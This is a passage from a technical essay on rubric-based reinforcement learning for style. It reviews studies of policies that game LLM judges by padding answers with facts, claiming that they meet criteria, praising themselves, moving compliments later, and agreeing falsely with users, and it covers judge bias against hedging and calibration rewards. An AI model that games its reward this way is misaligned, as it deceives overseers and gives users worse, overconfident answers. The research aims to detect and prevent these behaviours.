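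A reference panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward. On answers from the model before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

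Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test prompts and listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits).

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate of incorrect credits is 40%. A credit counts as incorrect only if every panel member rejects it, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

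| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate under the weak judge is better evidence of gaming than the rate's level. Suppose that between two checks the policy genuinely meets 60 more criteria and 600 remain unmet. A judge that wrongly passes a random 2% of unmet criteria at each check will add about 12 false credits, a sixth of all new credits, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. Much of the strong judge's steady 15–21% could be such noise.

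The weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's score improved much less and then flattened. If the judge's rate had risen because real gains had stopped, leaving mostly noise among the new credits, its reward should have levelled off too. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, follow the same pattern. When trained with the weak judge, the medical model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. When trained with the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the model trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its earlier gain, although the scores they list give 19%. It still finished above its score before training, so the run produced real improvement as well as false credit.

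The panel can also be wrong about which credits are false. The researchers measured all the judges' agreement with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "incorrect" credits may be the panel's mistakes.

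### Three kinds of judge error

To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers collected 53,447 incorrect credits. GPT-5.4 read the conflicting explanations in each case and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. The sentences fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial compounds (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts some of them.
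- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required statement, or leaves out the reason for it, and the judge fills the gap.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

Each of these has a likely counterpart in style. A judge might pass a short, flattering answer on "is concise and free of flattery" because it meets half of the criterion. It might decide that a reply "says what the advice depends on" because a reader could guess what that is. Or it might decide that a reply "responds to the user's grief" because it contains the word "grief".

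The grading instructions already told every judge to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met all its parts, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to be enough. This is a further reason to limit each criterion to one behaviour. Asking about one criterion per call made little difference, changing agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points on the expert-labelled medical answers.

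The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the two judges' mix of errors was nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as a sign of basic limits in rubric checking rather than the weaknesses of one model. But both training judges came from OpenAI, so they may share tendencies that other judges lack.

### When the answer meets more criteria and gets worse

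The second problem showed up in the medical run with the strong judge. On 500 prompts, the researchers had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before training. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. In a *rubric-free evaluation*, where they judged overall quality without seeing the rubric, the same three models preferred the model before training on 78.4% of prompts.

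Their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 explain much of the reversal:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It covered more of what the rubric asked for, but readers had to get through almost three times as much text to find it.

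This test was not entirely "rubric-free". The judges rated five listed qualities before giving an overall score, and they were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That last instruction is reasonable in medicine, but it describes the trained model's main weakness, so it may have widened the margin. No people compared the answers. However, all three judges independently rated the trained model's answers better on completeness and worse on accuracy, conciseness and relevance.

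Using a stronger judge during training reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one; in science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against the model it started from.

### Why the rubrics favoured longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the rubrics' balance between two kinds of criteria. A *presence criterion* rewards an answer for containing something, and an *absence criterion* rewards it for avoiding something. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

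| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence:* facts, lists and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| *Presence:* style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| *Presence:* safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| *Absence:* incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| *Absence:* other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

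Overall, the policy met presence criteria 14.9 percentage points more often after training and absence criteria 2.0 points less often. After weighting, the first change added about 13.4 points to the rubric score and the second subtracted less than 0.2, so breaking more prohibitions barely lowered the reward.

The imbalance makes sense because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or off the point. Safety disclaimers improved most, perhaps because a policy can add "see a doctor" to almost any medical answer.

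A bread rubric could fail in the same way. Suppose it gives one point for each of nine facts about starch, moisture and storage, and one point for "contains no unnecessary detail". A concise answer with four of the facts scores 5 out of 10. A rambling answer with seven of them fails the last criterion but still scores 7, because brevity is worth only as much as one fact.

To see whether the pattern held for individual prompts, the researchers followed each prompt across eight checkpoints. Pooling the prompts would have been misleading because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The number of absence criteria met was unrelated to length. The share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to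 presence criteria, which suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues say all this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain the model with different weights or with more absence criteria, and they ran each training configuration only once. They describe the milder effects on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight. But that balance can't explain why rubric-free ratings fell less on HealthBench prompts, since the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges didn't see them.

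Some evidence also counts against the explanation. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score didn't change. But HealthBench mostly rewards responses for what they include, so padding could easily increase without lowering the score. Settling the question would take a training run with rebalanced rubrics, followed by a comparison that doesn't use a rubric.

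Rubrics written only to correct style often favor absence criteria, which check that a response leaves something out. Both of K2's prescriptive rules are of this kind. When a developer adds such rules to a long list of required facts, the rules may carry too little weight to matter.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many preferences at once, and nobody knows which of them the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by adding a known preference themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

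reward = rubric score + α × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments α was 0.5. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy started to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

They tried four features: particular words, a pleasant tone with phrases such as good wishes, explicit self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. They counted hacking as having begun once the average bonus and the frequency of the feature among the highest-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

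| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Pleasant tone | VerInstruct | – | not observed |
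| Three-part format | HealthBench | – | not observed |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.20/0.80) / (0.32/0.68), or about 0.53. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

On each set of prompts, features with a higher ratio became common sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these features because they appear in good answers, whereas self-praise at first appears in answers that training discourages. They think the two runs without hacking may have been too short for the policy to discover a rare behaviour. Shapira and colleagues' formula supports the idea that rarity matters, since with a constant reward gap, a habit that starts in 0.1% of answers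 needs about three times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%.

Once discovered, a habit grew faster if the policy could produce it easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for the three-part format. The format was also the only habit that spread slowly once hacking had begun. Changing α to 0.3 or 1.0 moved the starting points but not their order, and the format still grew slowly.

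Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted preference, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7, in the same order.

Arena-Hard was less informative. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. The self-praising model trained on HealthBench scored 8.5, compared with 10.6 for its counterpart. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to some of the patterns that the hacked models produce. This is another reason for caution about K2's high creative-writing score, which comes from a later version of Arena-Hard.

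CHERRL can't show how often hacking happens in practice, because its bonus is large and consistent, while a real judge's preferences may be weak or depend on context. The evidence on timing comes from six hacked runs of one small model. For someone checking a style rubric, the most useful result is probably that self-praise appeared late. A developer who read only the answers from the first 200 or 300 steps of those runs would have found the early habits but missed self-praise, which was the worst of them.

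### Answers that vouch for themselves

Self-praise has also appeared in training runs where nobody planted a preference for it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models fooled the judge with verbose self-evaluations and other artifacts. He, Li and colleagues responded with criteria aimed specifically at gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), among other studies, for sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity in rubric training. K2's rule against explicit justification targets much the same behavior.

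The trick probably works because judges treat implied content as if it were stated. The policy can easily add a closing assurance, but it may lack the knowledge needed to meet the requirements.

A rule against self-praise works only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the reward the self-praise gains. In the four-item bread rubric, "answers the question" was worth two points out of seven and "no self-justification" was worth one. Suppose an answer doesn't address the question but ends by claiming that it does, and the judge accepts the claim. The answer gains 2/7 and loses 1/7, so the self-praise still raises the policy's reward even though the judge penalised it. The developer could raise the penalty, but a more direct solution is to remove such sentences before the judge assesses the content.

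The wording of a rule against self-praise also matters. In CHERRL's runs, self-praise included postscripts that evaluated the answer, declarations of compliance, and comments that the answer met the user's need. A rule against calling an answer "excellent" would miss most of these. K2's rule is broader. A policy might still get a similar effect by repeating the user's requirements as section headings, whatever the sections contain, though this is conjecture.

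### Compliments that move

A model trained with a rule against opening praise could move its compliments later instead of dropping them. Suppose a judge gives an answer 0.2 more for a compliment anywhere in it, perhaps because the compliment helps with a criterion such as "is engaging", and the rule subtracts 0.5 for a compliment in the first two sentences. An opening compliment then loses 0.3 overall, a compliment in the third sentence gains 0.2, and an answer without compliments gains nothing. Training would reduce opening compliments and increase later ones, and the developer's score for the rule would improve throughout.

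This movement of praise is also conjecture, because none of the experiments described here banned opening compliments and then counted the compliments in the rest of the answer. The closest evidence comes from CHERRL, where rewarding polite or reassuring closings on health prompts produced the fastest hacking. A policy can evidently learn very quickly to end on a pleasant note if the judge rewards it. That doesn't establish that an ordinary judge rewards such endings enough, or that banning compliments at the start of an answer would push praise towards the end.

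A developer can check whether a rule against opening compliments has worked by running the same prompts before and after training and counting the compliments in the first two sentences, the middle and the last paragraph of the responses. If the first count falls and the others stay the same, the rule has worked as intended. If the first count falls but the total doesn't, the model has only moved the praise.

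### Does less praise mean less sycophancy?

It would be more serious if the policy replaced praise with agreement. If a user insists that the fridge keeps bread fresh, the policy can no longer say "What a thoughtful observation!", but it can still say "Yes, the cold slows staling", which pleases the user and is false.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether praise and false agreement depend on the same process inside a model. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise.

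They then recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations for replies without it from the average for replies with it. The result is a direction they could add to the activations as the model wrote, a technique called steering.

In Qwen3-30B, steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the largest effect on praise or justified agreement averaged 1.0 point. Steering towards praise changed praise by 9.3 points, with side effects of 0.4 points. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

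Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that suppressing praise doesn't necessarily reduce false agreement. That is plausible, but their steering experiments increased praise, whereas a style rule is meant to reduce it. The praise was also synthetic, and they had no benchmark of natural flattery to confirm the result. Most importantly, steering changes one direction inside a fixed model, while reinforcement learning trains the model by reinforcing or discouraging whole answers.

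A ban on praise could reduce false agreement as a side effect if answers with praise endorse the user's mistakes more often than answers without it. Suppose half of a policy's answers contain praise, and 60% of those endorse the user's mistake, compared with 40% of the rest. Overall, the policy endorses the mistake half the time. If training only replaces the answers containing praise with more answers like the others, the rate falls to 40% and stops there, because the rule has nothing left to penalise. If the answers without praise endorsed mistakes *more* often, the same ban would increase false agreement. A developer can measure which case applies before training.

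The ban could also increase agreement in another way. If the judge gives higher scores to responses that please users, and praise no longer raises the score, agreeing with the user is one of the remaining ways to raise it. Neither the steering experiments nor the rubric experiments measured this, so it is also conjecture.

Research on personal advice gives another reason to doubt that a ban on compliments goes far enough. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its framework, ELEPHANT, covers five behaviours. Two of these, emotional validation and indirect language, are mainly matters of wording. The other three concern substance: endorsing bad conduct, suggesting only ways to cope when the situation calls for action, and accepting a questionable assumption.

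In their example of accepting the user's framing, a longboarder who has had several bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A chatbot can give sensible-looking steps for rebuilding confidence, without complimenting the user, and never mention that the fear may be protecting them. On 3,027 open-ended questions, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers on average, compared with 60% for human advisers. They offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for the advisers.

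Cheng and colleagues found the wording easier to change than the substance. When they instructed GPT-4o to avoid each behaviour, all its scores from the judge improved. But when they read the answers, they found that the model questioned users' assumptions only superficially, not in the helpful way that people did. These results come from prompting models that are now old, so they are indirect evidence about training a current one.

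Pushing a model to be more critical can make it condemn people who did nothing wrong. The researchers also used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, half of them by users the forum had found at fault. Llama 4 Scout wrongly cleared 34% of the users at fault. When instructed to be direct even if critical, it wrongly cleared only 8%, but the share of blameless users it condemned rose from 38% to 77%, and its overall accuracy fell from 64% to 57%. A criterion that rewarded only criticism of the user would give these less accurate answers a higher score.

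Tests of sycophancy can have the same weakness as rubrics against it. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation method, points out that ELEPHANT's measure of validation counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. *FIGS* also tested replies that people had deliberately made cold to minimise ELEPHANT's scores for validation, indirectness and framing. These replies passed ELEPHANT and the sycophancy part of FIGS, but most failed the part that assesses calibrated validation. Because people wrote the replies for the test, they don't show whether a policy would discover coldness during training. If it did, a developer who used such scores as the reward could not tell from them.

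## How rules against hedging produce overconfidence

*Kimi K2* acknowledges that Moonshot's rubrics may lead the model to overstate its certainty on ambiguous or subjective questions. Moonshot attributes this to the preference for a single clear answer and to a ban on hedging, which the paper does not print. It accepts that hedges can reflect real humility, but the judge often penalises them as "non-informative or performative". Moonshot adds that future versions may handle "calibrated uncertainty" in more detail. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right.

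Even without the exact wording of the ban, the effect of such a rule on honest doubt is easy to work out.

### Why warranted doubts disappear too

If a rule lowers the reward for every hedge by the same amount, whether or not the doubt is warranted, training will remove warranted doubts along with empty phrases. This happens because training makes lower-scoring answers less common.

The premise that a judge penalizes justified and unjustified hedges equally is the easier one to dispute. A judge with a reference answer could avoid penalizing justified hedges, but judges of open-ended answers rarely have one. Moonshot's use of "often" suggests that some hedges escape the penalty, but these aren't necessarily the justified ones.

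The judge's instructions may also rule out the distinction. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable judges' verdicts are, includes a prompt that counts any opposing argument, statement of uncertainty or caveat as hedging, and gives "with the exception of" as a sample phrase. By that definition, "Mammals give birth to live young, with the exception of the platypus and the echidnas" is hedged, although it would be false without the exception. The prompt was written for an experiment on judges, but a developer who reused it as a reward would train the policy to leave out such exceptions.

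### A policy that is 60% sure

Suppose a correct answer earns a policy 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each hedge subtracts h. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating it plainly earns 0.6 on average, and hedging it once earns 0.6 − h. At 95%, the averages are 0.95 and 0.95 − h, so a hedge lowers the average reward by the same amount however likely the answer is to be right.

A reward for correctness alone scores the hedged and unhedged wordings of an answer the same, so even a small penalty for hedging is enough to train the policy toward the unhedged one. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so when the answers in a group differ only in hedging, a tiny penalty can have as much effect as a large one.

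How much information readers lose depends on how far training goes. Suppose the policy is unsure about half of its questions and initially hedges on 80% of those and on 20% of the rest. Under the idealised training with a KL penalty described earlier, the odds of hedging shrink by the factor e^(−h/λ), whatever the policy's confidence:

| Training pressure, h/λ | Hedges when unsure | Hedges when sure | Share of plain answers on which the policy is unsure |
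|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 3% | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.2% | 49% |

The few remaining hedges are still good warnings. An answer without a hedge used to indicate that the policy was probably confident, but by the last row it is almost no evidence of confidence.

A different reward makes honesty the best choice. Ask the policy to state a probability that its answer is right, and deduct the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the policy is 60% sure, saying 60% costs

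0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

on average, and saying 100% costs 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. Any other figure also costs more than 0.24. This penalty is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts.

### Reward models disliked hedges before anyone banned them

Reward signals can penalise doubt without any written rule. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score answers about capital cities that were worded with different degrees of certainty. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott", 0.82 for answers with an expression of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain", and −1.86 for answers with an expression of doubt such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

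The human preferences used to train that model were much milder. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the annotators did not generally prefer certainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF, but more strengtheners than weakeners afterward.

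In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence alone. They made two versions of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the version with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair.

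Judges that only have to decide whether an answer is correct can show the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds strengtheners or weakeners to an answer without changing its content. The judge sees a reference answer, so it doesn't need to know the subject. The table gives the percentage of 844 correct answers from GPT-4 that each judge accepted:

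| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

More capable judges were generally more robust, though GPT-4o, among the strongest available at the time, lost 19 points on hedged answers. Most judges also marked down strengthened answers, but by less. The wording hardly affected human judges, who, on samples of 100 answers, were 87.3% accurate for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Together with the preference data, this suggests that people don't mistake hedges for errors, but are slightly less likely to pick a hedged answer when choosing which of two they prefer.

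GPT-4o's error rates imply a value for h. It wrongly accepted 17.9% of incorrect answers in plain wording and 11.4% in hedged wording. If GPT-4o supplied the reward, a policy that is 60% sure would earn, on average, 0.6 × 0.927 + 0.4 × 0.179 = 0.63 for a plain answer and 0.49 for a hedged one. That makes h 0.14, even though nobody told GPT-4o to penalise hedging.

A bias of this size can change which model looks better. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8%.

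### Judges from 2025, including K2

The bias is smaller in more recent judges, but it hasn't gone away. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took 351 pairs of answers with a known better one, and had a language model rewrite the better answer to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. They then measured how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts flipped:

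| Judge or reward model | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 68.4% |

Prometheus was trained specifically to act as a judge, so specialised training doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid this bias. The experiment differs from EMBER in that it changed both answers at once, so it can't separate a penalty for doubt from a bonus for confidence.

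K2's result is the most relevant, since K2 supplied the verdicts in its own training. The researchers tested the finished model, which may judge differently from the critic used during training. Some of the flips may also have been noise, since across all twelve biases in the benchmark K2 changed 437 verdicts from right to wrong but also 340 from wrong to right. Still, the researchers did not instruct K2 to penalise hedges, and the rubric that Moonshot describes would presumably add to any bias K2 already had.

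It is harder to tell whether K2 became overconfident as a writer. *Kimi K2* reports that the model invented or distorted material in 1.1% of summaries on one test and in 7.4% of answers on another that supplies source documents. These results are good, but they measure faithfulness to a supplied text. On SimpleQA, which tests short factual questions answered from memory, K2 got 31.0% right. The other 69% could be confident errors, hedged errors or admissions of ignorance, and K2's calibration depends on how many there were of each. Testing Moonshot's concern would require grading the answers for both correctness and expressed confidence, and comparing the finished model with the version from before reinforcement learning.

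*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) offers a small hint of what to expect from rules against hedging. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with prompts that praised either caution or competence. Praise for caution led to fewer confident errors and more hedging, while praise for competence led to shorter, riskier answers. The researchers didn't train the model, so the result shows only that changing the incentive wording can shift the kind of errors a model makes.

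### The case for penalising hedges

Many hedges are worth penalizing. If a chatbot ends 95% of its answers with "this may not be accurate", and those answers are right as often as the others, the phrase doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Readers also learn to skip it, so it doesn't warn them when there is a reason to doubt an answer.

Needless hedging can harm users as well as annoy them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the player saw the assistant's answer and either relied on it, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or looked the answer up for no points. In one version, the assistant hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. In another, it gave five wrong answers confidently. In a third, its wording always matched its accuracy.

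| Assistant's wording | Players' accuracy while the wording was misleading | Accuracy in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about some correct answers | 66% | 98% |
| Sure of some wrong answers | 76% | 86% |

Players with the well-calibrated assistant averaged 97% over the whole game. Needless hedges did more damage than confident errors at first, which supports Moonshot's dislike of them. But players recovered completely once the hedging became accurate, while players who had seen confident errors were still doing worse at the end. Each version had only 25 participants, all in the United States, and the questions were about obscure capitals.

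In an earlier part of the same study, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. When the answer contained a weakener, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. So when a ban on hedges removes a warranted hedge, readers treat the plain answer as a confident one.

### Penalising only the hedges that carry no information

A hedge is informative if answers that contain it are wrong more often than answers that don't. A developer can measure this before writing a rule. Suppose the policy answers 2,000 factual questions with known answers and gets 70% right overall. If answers containing "it is worth noting that" are also right 70% of the time, the phrase is uninformative and the rule can ban it. If answers containing "I'm not certain" are right only 40% of the time, banning the phrase would remove a useful warning.

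A model's hedges often carry some information about whether its answer is right. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, answers that expressed confidence were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. The models were badly overconfident, since nearly half of their confident answers were wrong, but readers would still have been right to trust those answers more than the hedged ones.

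The link between each hedge and error needs to be measured repeatedly during training. Once "I'm not certain" is the only hedge without a penalty, the policy may use it in place of the banned ones, and the phrase will then become a weaker sign of error. Averages can also hide differences between subjects, because the same phrase might be a good warning of error in medicine but only a habit in cooking.

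*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalises hedges only above an allowance. The problem there was different, since a captioning model can game the judge by hedging systematically. The method multiplies the reward by

e^(−0.1 × max(0, number of hedges − free allowance)),

and longer captions get a larger allowance. One hedge too many reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The researchers chose the factor of 0.1 without tuning it.

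A style rubric can easily allow a set number of hedges before any penalty applies, which prevents the complete loss of hedges that a flat penalty can cause. But this allowance ignores whether the hedges are in the right place. With an allowance of two, a policy could hedge two high-confidence claims and leave a guess unhedged without losing any reward.

### Paying for calibration directly

Damani and colleagues put the Brier score into the reward, so that the policy benefits from knowing when it might be wrong. Their method, RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe, has the policy reason, answer, and then state a probability q that the answer is correct. The reward is

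c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². A policy that is 60% sure therefore earns 0.36 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. Because p² rises with p, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the formula are necessary. If the reward were only −(q − c)², a policy could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. The squared form of the penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way of scoring forecasts, the honest answer would score 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again do better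 because it would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
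| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | – |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | – |
| RLCR, without written reasoning about doubt | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Answers became 2.7 times as long, mostly because the policy wrote out its reasons for doubt. Much of the benefit remained when the researchers told the policy to skip that step.

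The comparison with ordinary training somewhat overstates RLCR's advantage, because the correctness-only model had never practised stating a probability. The second model is a stronger baseline, and RLCR's lead over it is modest, though that baseline needs two large models. On mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the second model did equally well. A short warm-up on examples of reasoning about doubt improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

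An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, since stated confidence is off by about 21 percentage points on average. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

Later researchers have kept the formula. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) presents it as background to its own training method. *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts the same Brier penalty and also has the policy report its confidence in the reasoning behind the answer.

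RLCR needs a known answer for every training question, but Leng and colleagues offer two methods that don't. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, using the original human preferences to tell good answers from bad. On a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 8B policy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF.

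The other method adjusts the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the policy claims 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. This too reduced calibration error in the experiments. But the adjustment is a straight line in s, so a policy that pursued it fully would claim 100% for every answer it expected to score above average and 0% for the rest, and would never say 60%.

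Both methods also use the reward model's score as the measure of quality. A policy trained this way learns to predict that score, which matches the truth only as far as the reward model is accurate. In a closed loop like K2's, the policy would learn to predict the scores it gives itself.

### From a probability to a sentence

A well-calibrated confidence score helps only if readers see it or the wording reflects it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", readers who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling presents no data, but the point applies to RLCR, which trains the stated confidence score but not the wording of the answer.

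According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues found in 2025 that models hedge inconsistently, and that fine-tuning their wording improved the match between their hedges and their confidence.

A developer could also combine a calibration reward with a style rule, but the rule would need care. "I'm about 60% sure" is a self-assessment, and a judge that applied K2's ban literally would penalise it. Suppose each such statement costs h, and the reward treats a plain answer as a claim of 100% confidence, which is roughly how Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' participants read plain answers. With the RLCR formula, an honest statement of confidence p is worth (1 − p)² more than a plain answer before the penalty. It therefore pays to express doubt when

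(1 − p)² > h.

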